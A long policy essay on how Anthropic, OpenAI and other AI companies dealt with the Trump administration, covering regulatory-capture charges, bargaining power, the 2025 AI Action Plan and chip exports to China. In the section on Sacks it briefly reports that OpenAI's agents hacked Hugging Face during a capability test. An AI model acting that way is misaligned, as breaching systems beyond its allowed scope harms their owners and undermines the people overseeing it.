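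Four law firms sued over Trump's orders and won. In March 2026 the administration said it would drop its appeals, and Jamie Raskin, a Democratic congressman, said "there's no safety in appeasement", Truthout reported. The administration reversed its decision a day later. In Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Firms Who Surrendered to Trump's Demands Ended up Losing* (2026), John Relman, a civil rights lawyer, argued that it wanted to preserve its deals with other firms, which he thought would be unenforceable once the rulings became final.

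But companies that resist are also exposed to officials' discretion, and a company on good terms with officials may get a bad decision reversed sooner. Showing that accommodation gives no protection would require a case in which a favoured company lost a benefit for no apparent reason other than officials' discretion. OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 is close to such a case, but officials' worries about the model's security could explain the restriction.

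Being close to one party also becomes a problem when the other gains power. In March 2026, six Democratic senators questioned six AI companies about their Pentagon work, according to Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office (*Gillibrand, Colleagues Press For Answers On AI Companies' Engagements With DOD*, 2026). Elizabeth Warren was already investigating OpenAI's contract. After the Democrats won Congress that November, Markey joked about the "new forests" needed for the subpoenas, according to Lau and colleagues.

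A favour from the administration can become a liability, as it did for Nvidia. Trump and Vance pressed the company's board to reinstate Jensen Huang after he resigned in a scandal, and five Democratic senators said that Americans "deserve to know why". The scandal would have attracted investigators anyway, but Trump's help gave them something else to investigate.

Opposing Trump would not have kept companies out of partisan trouble. In August, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Big AI subsidizes the Left — then begs Trump for protection* (2026) attacked both OpenAI and Anthropic, although OpenAI had been much friendlier to the administration. A better test will be whether committees in the new Congress treat companies that supported Trump more harshly than companies that did similar work but criticised him.

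### What a public refusal can achieve

Critics of accommodation also argue for refusing in public. Transformer's *The DoD fight is about much more than Anthropic* argued that, because checks on the government were failing, companies had to "stand up and defend civil liberties themselves". It endorsed calling the dispute a "loyalty test" and expressed hope that companies would be happy to fail it.

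A company that refuses publicly can set a norm by showing other companies where it stands. Employees of Google and OpenAI made this argument in an open letter, which said the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in" (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). More than 200 had signed by 27 February, and nearly 900 by 10 March (Fortune, 2026). More than 30 employees, including Google DeepMind's chief scientist Jeff Dean, then filed a court brief supporting Anthropic (Zeff, *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*, 2026).

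But knowing where a competitor stands helps only if each company would rather refuse as long as the others do. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company that is certain its competitor will refuse still does better by accepting the contract. OpenAI knew Anthropic had refused and signed anyway, though it says its contract protects the same limits. The norm would exist if other companies wrote equally firm limits into their contracts and kept them when a customer objected.

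Refusing can also help a company keep its staff. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic "cannot fold", because it had recruited people by promising to be responsible and might lose many of them if it gave in. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over its Pentagon deal. According to Strom, Paul Weiss lost more than 260 lawyers in the year after its settlement, 70 percent more than in the year before. But Dave McGowan, a law professor, told Strom that the firms that settled would probably still fill their recruiting classes, because they pay well and students have debts.

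A refusal can inform voters because it makes a private contract negotiation public. Amodei used his refusal to explain that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology filed a brief about this advocacy, in which the ACLU (2026) argued that existing law was inadequate. Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies restricting military use of their AI as to say the military should use it however it wants. The poll shows that the public largely agreed with Anthropic, but without a comparison to opinion before the dispute, it can't show whether the refusal changed anyone's mind.

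A company that refuses openly can also defend itself in court. Wiblin hoped a victory for Anthropic would set a precedent protecting the whole industry from economic coercion. The four law firms that sued Trump all won in the district courts and reported higher profits per partner for 2025, according to Relman. But their cases were unusually easy because, as McGowan explained, Trump had stated his retaliatory purpose in the text of the orders. The Pentagon instead justified its designations on national-security grounds, and courts have so far split over them.

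Some people think a company should not refuse such demands. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Wiblin conceded that this could justify ending Anthropic's contract, but not trying to destroy the company. Similarly, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic and the DoW*, Ball found the government's principle "entirely defensible" and thought it should simply stop doing business with companies that rejected its terms.

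A more practical objection is that Anthropic could have kept its principles with less of a fight. A Semafor columnist argued that compromises were available and that smart companies play down their differences with the government. Quiet bargaining may get a company better terms, as OpenAI's revised contract suggests. But it leaves competitors and voters, the people a public refusal is meant to reach, with less information.

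## Two other views: self-interest and bargaining power

People who argue for or against accommodation usually assume that a company like Anthropic sincerely wants safer AI, and that its behaviour towards the administration affects what it gets in return. David Sacks and other allies of the president reject the first assumption and see the company's arguments about safety as a business strategy. The second is also open to doubt, because a company's influence may depend mostly on what it has, such as a model the government needs.

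### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, started the quarrel with a speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), which he published on 13 October 2025. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, but the child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, while people who look closely at AI find "a real and mysterious creature". Clark said he was "deeply afraid", partly because AI systems had begun to help build their successors. He urged the public to force companies like his to share economic data, monitor harm to children and mental health, and publish details about misaligned systems, whose goals differ from what people want.

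Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded on X within a day or so. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Sacks was accusing Anthropic of using fear to win rules that its smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

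Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). The following week, Amodei published his statement on Anthropic's agreements with Trump.

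One line in Clark's speech fits Sacks's reading. Clark said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", and he expected a crisis. But he was asking for disclosure requirements that would apply to Anthropic itself, and he did not propose a licence that would keep start-ups out of the market.

Sacks had been making a milder version of the charge since May 2025. On a podcast that month he called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about", but said Anthropic was hyping them beyond the evidence and had "an agenda", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). His claim about the evidence now looks weaker, because in July 2026 OpenAI's agents worked together to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Even The American Conservative's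 *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, which is hostile to Amodei, says that episode gave his warnings more urgency.

By August 2026 Sacks was attacking a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an AI oversight body modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. Amodei supported the proposal. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that waits for testing would delay models while China moved ahead.

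Conservative writers have also made this charge. PJ Media's *Anthropic Wants a Reset. Trump Should Think Twice* pointed to the former Biden officials on Anthropic's staff and argued that limits on chip exports helped the company by holding back its competitors. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argued that Anthropic needed AI to remain an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue kept accelerating. The American Conservative went furthest and accused the leading companies of forming a cartel. It argued that if they all agreed to slow down, each could spend less on training without fear of being overtaken.

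### Who would pay for the rules

SB 53 was an odd law for Anthropic to support if it wanted to burden start-ups, because it exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. Suppose complying with a safety law costs $5 million a year (an invented figure). Without the exemption, a start-up with $10 million in revenue would pay half of it to comply; with the exemption, it would pay nothing. Anthropic, which had annualised revenue of $47 billion in May 2026, would pay about 0.01 percent of its revenue.

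A developer just above the threshold would pay 1 percent of its revenue, roughly 94 times Anthropic's share, so the law could still favour the largest companies over medium-sized ones. But Anthropic's main rivals are Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, all of which could easily afford a cost of that size.

Amodei has made a broader version of this point. The investor Gavin Baker argued that regulation would concentrate AI in a few hands. Amodei called that a "false choice" and said that stricter requirements for the leading companies could help smaller ones catch up, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Defends AI Regulation As Shield Against Corporate Monopolies*.

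Sacks has a better case against a federal bill that began circulating in Congress in October 2026. He says that Anthropic wrote it and that it would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOPs). Leading models now use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks also warned that a start-up that fine-tunes (further trains) an open-weight model of that size "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime", as quoted in OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*.

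For example, a start-up might take a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOPs and add 10²² of its own. Its product would exceed the threshold even though the start-up had done only a thousandth as much training as the original developer. Whether all the duties would apply to the start-up depends on whose training the bill counts and whether it exempts small companies. Press coverage of the threshold has relied on Sacks's description, and his "presumably" suggests that he was inferring part of it.

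Congress could raise the threshold or add a revenue exemption like California's. Anthropic would lose little by agreeing if it mainly wanted to test the most dangerous models, so resistance would suggest that it wanted to burden start-ups. Sacks himself said that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

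Open-weight models are a harder case. Anthropic's position on them is weak evidence of its motives, because its commercial interest and its safety argument both support it. Free models compete with Claude, and their makers cannot recall them after release. Amodei wants the government to test them as they approach the frontier. In July 2026 Sacks objected to calling Chinese open models "tainted" by stolen intellectual property. He said American companies such as Cursor had built on one of them and that Anthropic "doesn’t want to have the competition", as *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reported.

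The policies Anthropic has declined to ask for are more informative. An established company using regulation to protect itself would normally want a weak federal law that overrides state laws and shields compliant companies from lawsuits. In an essay on 30 November 2026, Amodei instead wrote that states should mostly be free to go further than federal law and that compliance should not shield AI companies from liability, as Mowshowitz recounts in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic also said it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, though smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

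Still, rules can be a light burden on a company that already follows them. Mowshowitz points out that the major laboratories already test their models before release, and he doubts that mandatory tests and audits would have "teeth". He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept another for its own use. If the new duties mostly describe what Anthropic does anyway, its support for them is weaker evidence of sincerity.

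The financial evidence is thin. Anthropic's shares rose sharply on the day Amodei published the November essay, as Nitzberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*. The company had listed its shares less than two weeks earlier. Investors may have expected the rules to protect it, or they may have bought for an unrelated reason. The investment firm Wedbush expected the essay to have little near-term effect on Anthropic's revenue or costs, according to EconoTimes.

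Critics also disagree about what Anthropic would gain from a slowdown. OhmyNews suggested that Amodei wanted a slowdown because Google was catching up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thought Anthropic was winning the race and had just had two profitable quarters. The American Conservative, by contrast, described companies that need a cartel to stem their losses. If self-interest can explain the same essay whether Anthropic is leading or falling behind, making money or losing it, the explanation is too flexible to show much.

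### Would self-interest make the policy wrong?

The American Conservative compares the supporters of AI regulation to "bootleggers and Baptists". In the original story, Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers support it because it lets them sell more illegal liquor. Their profits are a good reason to distrust what they say about the ban, but don't show whether it reduces drunkenness. Similarly, Anthropic's interests are a reason to discount claims that only Anthropic can check, but they have no bearing on whether a model can hack a hospital.

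The same suspicion can support opposite policies. In September 2026 Sacks told the laboratories to slow down on their own and stop asking for anything in return, and said that product liability rather than an approval regime should discipline AI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Sacks has commercial reasons for his position too, because he is a venture capitalist and venture capitalists invest in start-ups. Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, shares much of Sacks's distrust but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the industry cannot restrain itself, and that outside monitors matter only if serious government penalties back them up.

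Motives matter more when a company helps choose its own inspectors. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, and conservative critics say the likely candidates are too close to him. The American Conservative notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. It adds that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that Anthropic and its associates control the whole network of evaluators.

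A funder's marriage does not amount to control, but an evaluator that depends on a company for a large fee has an obvious reason to judge it leniently. Congress could fix this by having a public body choose and pay the evaluators. According to Hot Air's own summary, Amodei's plan already calls for testing by government agencies or by organisations they license.

Some conservative objections would hold even if Amodei's motives were entirely selfless. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asks how an agency could set safety standards for systems whose makers say they understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside them. It points out that regulators learned from decades of plane crashes before arriving at today's aviation rules. That is a serious problem for any approval regime, though companies judging their own models understand them no better and have more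 to gain from finding them safe.

If the self-interest view is right, the "value of the policy" in choosing between accommodation and opposition is its value to the company, which may differ from its value to the public. A company that wants a rule because it hurts competitors might cooperate or campaign very skilfully and leave the public worse off. The evidence from SB 53 and from Amodei's position on liability weakens the case for self-interest as the main explanation of Anthropic's conduct, but the 10²⁵ threshold supports it if Sacks has described the threshold correctly.

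### Influence as bargaining power

On the bargaining-power view, a company gains influence when officials would be worse off ignoring it. A sincere and courteous company can still get nothing if officials don't need to give it anything. The most obvious source of this power is a model that the government cannot easily replace. High revenue lets a company walk away from a contract, and public concern makes it riskier for politicians to dismiss its warnings. Allies in Congress can hold hearings and amend bills. A good legal claim can force officials to act even if they detest the company.

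Policy analysts have described events that fit this view, though they have not presented it as a general theory. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, describes the policy reversal that ended in the June export controls as taking "a few head-spinning weeks". Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary, was criticising the policy as incoherent rather than explaining its cause. But the obvious change in those weeks was in what the models could do, and no company's behaviour toward the administration changed as much as the policy did.

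Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that officials lifted the June restrictions on both Anthropic and the friendlier OpenAI within weeks, after informal negotiations. Constantin (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were soon calling his crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. Their earlier support had not protected them when officials became alarmed.

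However, goodwill could help a company in informal negotiation. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this kind of rule by executive pressure "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent and less stable than ordinary law. Under such a system, the government may decide whether to act based on capability, but a company's conduct may still affect the terms.

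In a simple account of bargaining, a supplier's leverage is the most the government should concede to keep it, which is the difference in value between its model and the next best one. If the government values Claude at 100 and the best substitute at 90, Anthropic can extract concessions worth up to 10. If Anthropic builds a model worth 150 while the substitute stays at 90, its leverage rises to 60. Once a competitor reaches 140, the leverage falls back to 10, even though Claude is as good as before.

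This kind of leverage is therefore temporary and depends on a lead over competitors. That is awkward for a company worried about the pace of AI, because the surest way to keep its influence is to keep racing. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint that Anthropic's strategy of leading the field to set a good example pushes other companies to race too.

### What the bargaining-power view predicts

If bargaining power determines how the administration treats a company, that treatment should change when the company's model capabilities or outside events change, even if its behaviour stays the same, and should change little when only its behaviour changes.

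| What changes | If conduct decides treatment | If bargaining power decides treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A company becomes friendlier, and nothing else changes | Officials treat it better | Officials treat it much as before |
| A company's model becomes harder to replace, and its conduct stays the same | Officials treat it much as before | Officials offer it more, even if they dislike it |
| Models become dangerous enough to alarm officials | Officials restrict unfriendly companies and spare friendly ones | Officials restrict companies with similar models alike |
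| A competitor matches the company's best model | Officials treat it much as before | Officials concede less to it |

The prediction is useful only if people judge a company's power before they see how officials treat it. Otherwise they can explain any outcome afterwards by pointing to some power the company had or lacked. Several sources of power are visible in advance, including revenue, test results, opinion polls, seats in Congress and court rulings.

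A company's conduct and its bargaining power also affect each other. Anthropic gained some of its leverage by cooperating, because supplying the Pentagon early made Claude difficult to remove from military systems. A public refusal can win a company popular support, and a company that knows the government needs it may be more willing to refuse. The best evidence will come from periods when only one of them changed, such as a few weeks in which a company released a much stronger model while its lawsuits, contracts and public criticism of the administration continued as before.

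## What cooperation achieved on the AI Action Plan and chip exports

On 6 February 2025 the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what its AI strategy should contain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all replied in March, four months before officials published the AI Action Plan. Because the companies made their requests before the administration's decisions were known, comparing the requests with the plan is a good way to look for influence. Chip exports to China are a harder test, because Anthropic asked officials to ban sales that Nvidia badly wanted to make.

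### The March 2025 submissions

All three companies were polite. Lehane (2025) quoted Trump and Vance on the first page of OpenAI's letter. Google borrowed Vance's phrase "catch lightning in a bottle" in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025). Anthropic (2025) commended Trump's work on energy. But the companies did not all want the same things, as Meyer (2025) pointed out that month in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*.

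Anthropic expected AI systems that could match Nobel Prize winners in most fields as early as late 2026 or 2027, and most of its requests followed from that. It wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic, for national-security dangers. It reported that its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet was getting better at parts of biological weapons work. DeepSeek's R1, a free Chinese model, had answered most of the questions it was asked about such weapons, even clearly malicious ones. Anthropic also wanted tighter chip controls, better security at AI laboratories and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027.

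OpenAI offered voluntary testing in its letter in return for protection from state laws, though Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that such protection would require an act of Congress. Google wanted preemption of state laws without such a trade, and complained that policymakers had given "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI.

The table sets these requests beside the plan, whose full text is in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), and beside the known results.

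| Subject | Anthropic's request | OpenAI's request | Google's request | Action Plan, July 2025 | Known results by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing | Keep the testing institute; require tests if evidence shows critical risks | Voluntary testing through one federal office | Voluntary tests led by the Commerce Department | CAISI tests frontier models in partnership with developers | Agreements with five companies; a $10 million budget; testing still voluntary |
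| Interpretability and control research | None | None | Research on safety benchmarks and safeguards | A research programme led by a Pentagon agency | Unclear |
| Biosecurity | Tests of whether models help with weapons | Classified threat information for companies | Tests for biological and other weapons risks | Screening of synthetic DNA orders; tests of models | Unclear |
| Energy permits | Faster permits; 50 gigawatts by 2027 | Exemptions from environmental review; a law to speed up power lines | Permit and power-line reform | New exemptions; federal land for data centres | An executive order on data-centre permits |
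| Federal adoption | AI wherever federal employees process text, images, audio or video | Faster security approval and buying | Simpler buying from several suppliers | Frontier models for all federal employees who could benefit | Claude offered for $1, then a presidential order to drop it |
| Transparency rules | Encourage companies to share more | Protect information that companies share | Oppose overbroad disclosure rules | No duty on developers | No federal law; a state law in California |
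| Chip controls | Control the H20; cut smuggling; fund enforcement | Strict limits for China, looser ones for friendly countries | "Balanced" controls | Better enforcement; chip location checks; no mention of the H20 | H200 sales to China approved; a new rule on rented computing power |
| Preemption | None | Relief from state frontier-model laws | Federal law to override state frontier-model laws | Less federal AI money for states with burdensome rules | An executive order against state AI laws |

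White House officials expected to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). They moved fastest where Trump could sign an order, as he did on data-centre permits the day the plan came out. That October, OpenAI (2025) praised the plan in a letter to the science office and welcomed an Energy Department move to streamline state-by-state processes slowing energy projects.

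### What the administration wanted anyway

Six large companies asked for faster permits, and Trump had made energy supply a priority from his first day in office. If there was already a 95 percent chance that officials would include faster permits in the plan, the companies' requests together could have raised it by at most 5 percentage points. The same reasoning applies to federal use of AI, which suited both the companies that sold it and an administration that wanted a cheaper and faster government.

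The companies may have had more effect on the details. Dinesh's *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a student paper from Georgetown University, compares seven companies' submissions with the finished plan. OpenAI had suggested "categorical exclusions", which exempt a type of project from detailed environmental review, and officials recommended new ones for data centres. Some agencies already had such exclusions, so officials could have thought of them without OpenAI. Meta had asked for a nationwide data-centre permit under the Clean Water Act, and officials agreed to explore one. That request was more distinctive and is perhaps the best evidence that a submission affected the plan, though it has nothing to do with safety.

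Dinesh goes too far when he argues that the similarities cannot be coincidence because federal law makes agencies consider the comments they receive. That duty applies when agencies write binding regulations, and the plan was only advisory. Officials can also consider a comment and then do what they already intended to do. Dinesh also wrongly says that Meta was the only leading company to discuss open-weight models, and he credits it with the plan's support for them on that basis. In OpenAI's submission, Lehane called the choice between open and closed models a false one and wanted open models available to developers in friendly countries.

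IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, made a broader comparison between the plan and comments from 755 organisations. The plan included worker training, data centres, and cooperation between government and industry, which many organisations had requested. The campaign against "woke AI" came mostly from the administration, which also went further on export controls than most commenters had. The plan left out privacy law, copyright, and limits on high-risk uses of AI, although these were also common requests.

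OpenAI and Google had both asked the government to protect their ability to train models on copyrighted material. Trump supported a flexible approach to copyright in his speech announcing the plan, but the plan itself contains nothing on the subject, so even companies that shared the administration's preference for light regulation did not get everything they asked for.

### Which safety requests officials granted

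The best case that Anthropic influenced the plan concerns testing. Anthropic had asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, the Biden-era office that became CAISI. Trump had revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back, so he might well have closed the office too. Instead, officials gave it a large role in the plan.

Other companies made similar requests, though. OpenAI suggested "reimagining" the same office, and Google wanted the Commerce Department to test models for weapons and hacking risks. Amazon asked for federal support for the science of testing, according to Dinesh. These companies had their own reasons. OpenAI wanted its trade, and Google hoped that foreign governments would accept one set of American tests instead of running their own. Even if Anthropic had said nothing, officials would have heard the request from three of the largest companies in the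 industry.

Of the three, only Anthropic raised mandatory testing. It wrote that the government first needed the ability to gather evidence of critical national-security risks, and that developers should have to test their systems if there was such evidence. Officials adopted the testing but did not make it mandatory.

*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard working paper published a month before the plan, suggests that Anthropic was isolated within its industry. The researchers used a language model to sort the 10,068 public comments by their view of AI, and read 45 of them closely. They found that safety advocacy was "largely absent" from industry, with Anthropic a notable exception. The automated sorting was imperfect, since two models they compared agreed on a comment's outlook only about 85 percent of the time, but the researchers read Anthropic's submission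 themselves.

Anthropic also wanted help protecting its models from theft, and the plan follows its letter more closely on this subject. Anthropic had asked for channels through which AI laboratories and intelligence agencies could share warnings about threats, like the information-sharing centres that already serve critical infrastructure. Officials recommended an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, but meant it for infrastructure operators. Anthropic had also asked for security standards for the computing clusters that train and run AI. Officials recommended standards for high-security AI data centres, but these were for military and intelligence facilities. Anthropic wanted to protect the laboratories themselves, and on that officials made only a general promise to work with developers on security.

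Two of the plan's more valuable safety measures were not requested in any of the three letters. In one, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead a research programme on interpretability (working out how a model produces its answers), on controlling AI systems, and on making them harder to trick. The other would require institutions with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. Officials wanted this requirement enforced, rather than relying on suppliers' own assurances.

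Companies may have suggested these ideas in private. But officials had a military reason for the research, because unpredictable models are hard to use when lives are at stake. Policy institutes, including the Center for a New American Security and Georgetown's CSET, had also submitted comments, according to Just Security.

### Anthropic's account of its success

On the day officials published the plan, Anthropic said many of the recommendations "reflect" its March submission. That description is fair, because the two documents overlap a lot. But the overlap is weak evidence that Anthropic influenced the plan, because it is greatest on energy, federal adoption and voluntary testing, which other companies also requested.

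Anthropic also overstated some of the overlap between the plan and what it had asked for in March. It said the plan proposed having the White House budget office address "resource constraints, procurement limitations, and programmatic obstacles" to federal use of AI. Anthropic had used those same words in March, but they do not appear in AGORA's text of the plan, where the nearest measures are a set of purchasing tools and a council of agencies' chief AI officers. Anthropic praised the plan's interpretability research too, though it had not asked for any in March.

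Anthropic could have cited a better example. In March it had wanted federal surveys to collect more detail on how people and businesses use AI, so that officials could anticipate economic disruption. In the plan, officials told the statistical agencies to study AI's effects on jobs and wages using data they already collected. This was less than Anthropic wanted, but it had the same purpose.

Anthropic's regret about transparency was also partly justified. It said it would have liked the plan to do more, and officials had put no disclosure duty on developers. But Anthropic had not clearly asked for one in March. It had suggested that the administration "encourage" companies to share more about their testing and security, and had linked to its fuller case for regulation only in a footnote. Google argued the other side much more bluntly, asking the government to oppose disclosure rules that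 would expose trade secrets or help people get around a model's safeguards.

Anthropic may have softened its request to make the rest of the letter more welcome. If so, it was less clear about a policy whose absence it later regretted, and got nothing visible in return. It may also have worked out what it wanted only later, since by July it had published its own proposal for transparency rules. A firm request in March would probably have failed anyway, because the administration had made clear that it disliked such rules. But it would have shown whether officials would grant a friendly company something they did not already want.

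### CAISI after the plan

Officials gave CAISI a part in 17 of the plan's recommended actions. Its tasks included testing American models, looking for hidden vulnerabilities in foreign ones, examining Chinese models for propaganda, helping write security standards and recruiting leading researchers. Its $10 million annual budget averages less than $600,000 per action. Anthropic had urged the administration to keep investing in the office. When the plan appeared, IAPP pointed out that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, had already lost staff and funding.

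CAISI did not gain much power either. The plan does not let it demand a model, order a company to fix one or delay a release, and Trump's June 2026 order did not change that. CAISI's testing agreements now cover most of the leading American developers, but because it no longer publishes its findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the tests changed anything.

The companies' support may have helped the office survive in 2025. If so, that mattered because a team of specialists would take time to rebuild. But their support did not get the office enough money to do its work well, or the authority to act on its findings.

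### The H20

Nvidia introduced the H20 in 2024 for sale in China, and in March 2025 American export controls still did not cover it. Anthropic called this a loophole and asked the administration to close it. The H20 was worse than Nvidia's H100 for initial model training but very good at generating text. The speed of text generation depends heavily on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from memory. Fast generation was becoming more valuable because developers had begun to improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that score well. Newer "reasoning" models also write out long chains of working before they answer.

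The administration restricted the H20 that spring, after Anthropic had named the chip in its letter. The restriction might well have happened without Anthropic or OpenAI, although the timing made it look like a success for Anthropic. Controls on chips for China had started in Trump's first term, so officials hardly needed Anthropic to suggest extending them. OpenAI had also proposed that the government might expand controls to chips for reinforcement learning and large-scale text generation.

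By July the administration had reversed its restriction on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Anthropic objected in the same post where it praised the Action Plan. Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, made chips with more raw computing power but struggled to produce enough, and no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth. Anthropic therefore argued that the sales would relieve a serious shortage in China. It also rejected the hope that buying American chips would make Beijing less determined to produce its own.

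Anthropic argued against the H20 decision by quoting the plan's statement that the United States should deny its adversaries advanced computing power, but this did not change the decision. The statement was too general to commit anyone to restricting a particular chip, and the H20 did not appear in the plan. The chip had not changed between spring and summer, so new technical evidence is unlikely to explain the reversal. A more plausible explanation is a change in what the administration wanted from trade with China. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had courted Trump, also favored selling.

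Dinesh treats the plan's section on export enforcement as a defeat for Google, OpenAI and Meta. But OpenAI had asked for strict limits on China and looser ones for friendly countries, and Google wanted more resources for the agency that enforces the controls. The administration could therefore tighten enforcement against smugglers without upsetting these companies much. A request to ban a chip that Nvidia wanted to sell openly was politically much harder to grant.

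### The H200

In December 2025 the administration also agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that this followed months of lobbying by Huang. Amodei had publicly opposed such sales less than two months earlier.

Nvidia probably won more because of Huang's close relationship with Trump and the large export business he was offering than because of its spending on lobbyists. From 2020 to the summer of 2025, it spent $2.2 million on federal lobbying, according to Dinesh's figures, compared with $1.4 million for Anthropic, $2.6 million for OpenAI and $90.9 million for Meta.

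There is no sign that officials limited sales to approved customers because of Anthropic. Someone defending the company's approach could argue that officials would have set even looser terms if nobody had objected. That may be right, but critics in Congress were also objecting.

The condition was also less strict than it sounds. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. In its March 2025 letter, Anthropic had worried that orders of fewer than 1,700 H100 chips could go to certain countries outside China without review. The approvals for China came to more than 500 times that number, though officials had reviewed them.

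None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia said it later halted H200 shipments to China. For a while, Anthropic got something close to the result it wanted. But the administration had not withdrawn its permission, so the policy had not changed.

### Why chip policy tightened in November 2026

Chip policy began to shift toward Anthropic's position only after a scandal at Nvidia. On 29 October 2026, The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a woman close to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that was a major Nvidia customer and already faced accusations of helping restricted chips reach China. Huang acknowledged an affair with her and resigned a few days later.

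The Times also reported that Commerce Department agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. If Nvidia's intervention slowed the case, the company influenced both the chip rules and how officials enforced them.

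On 16 November the department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which restricts what American firms can sell them. Officials may have been working on the rule before the scandal, since they issued it only nine days after the Times published an investigation of the H200 approvals. The publicity seems more likely to have prompted the Megaspeed listing, because the department had known about the smuggling allegations for at least a year.

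Members of Congress meanwhile tried to attach chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. The most far-reaching proposal, a revised version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and ban remote access to them. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill. Lau and colleagues attribute the push largely to the scandal and to criticism of how the administration had policed sales. Brian Mast, a Republican committee chairman, released the licensing records.

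By then Anthropic had been arguing for tighter controls for more than a year and a half. Its public opposition may have given legislators arguments, and it had left the company free to support a ban when one became possible. A company that had praised the H200 decision to please Trump would have found it harder to support one. But journalists, a Republican committee chairman and Huang's own conduct created the political opportunity. At the start of December, Congress had still not passed the restrictions.

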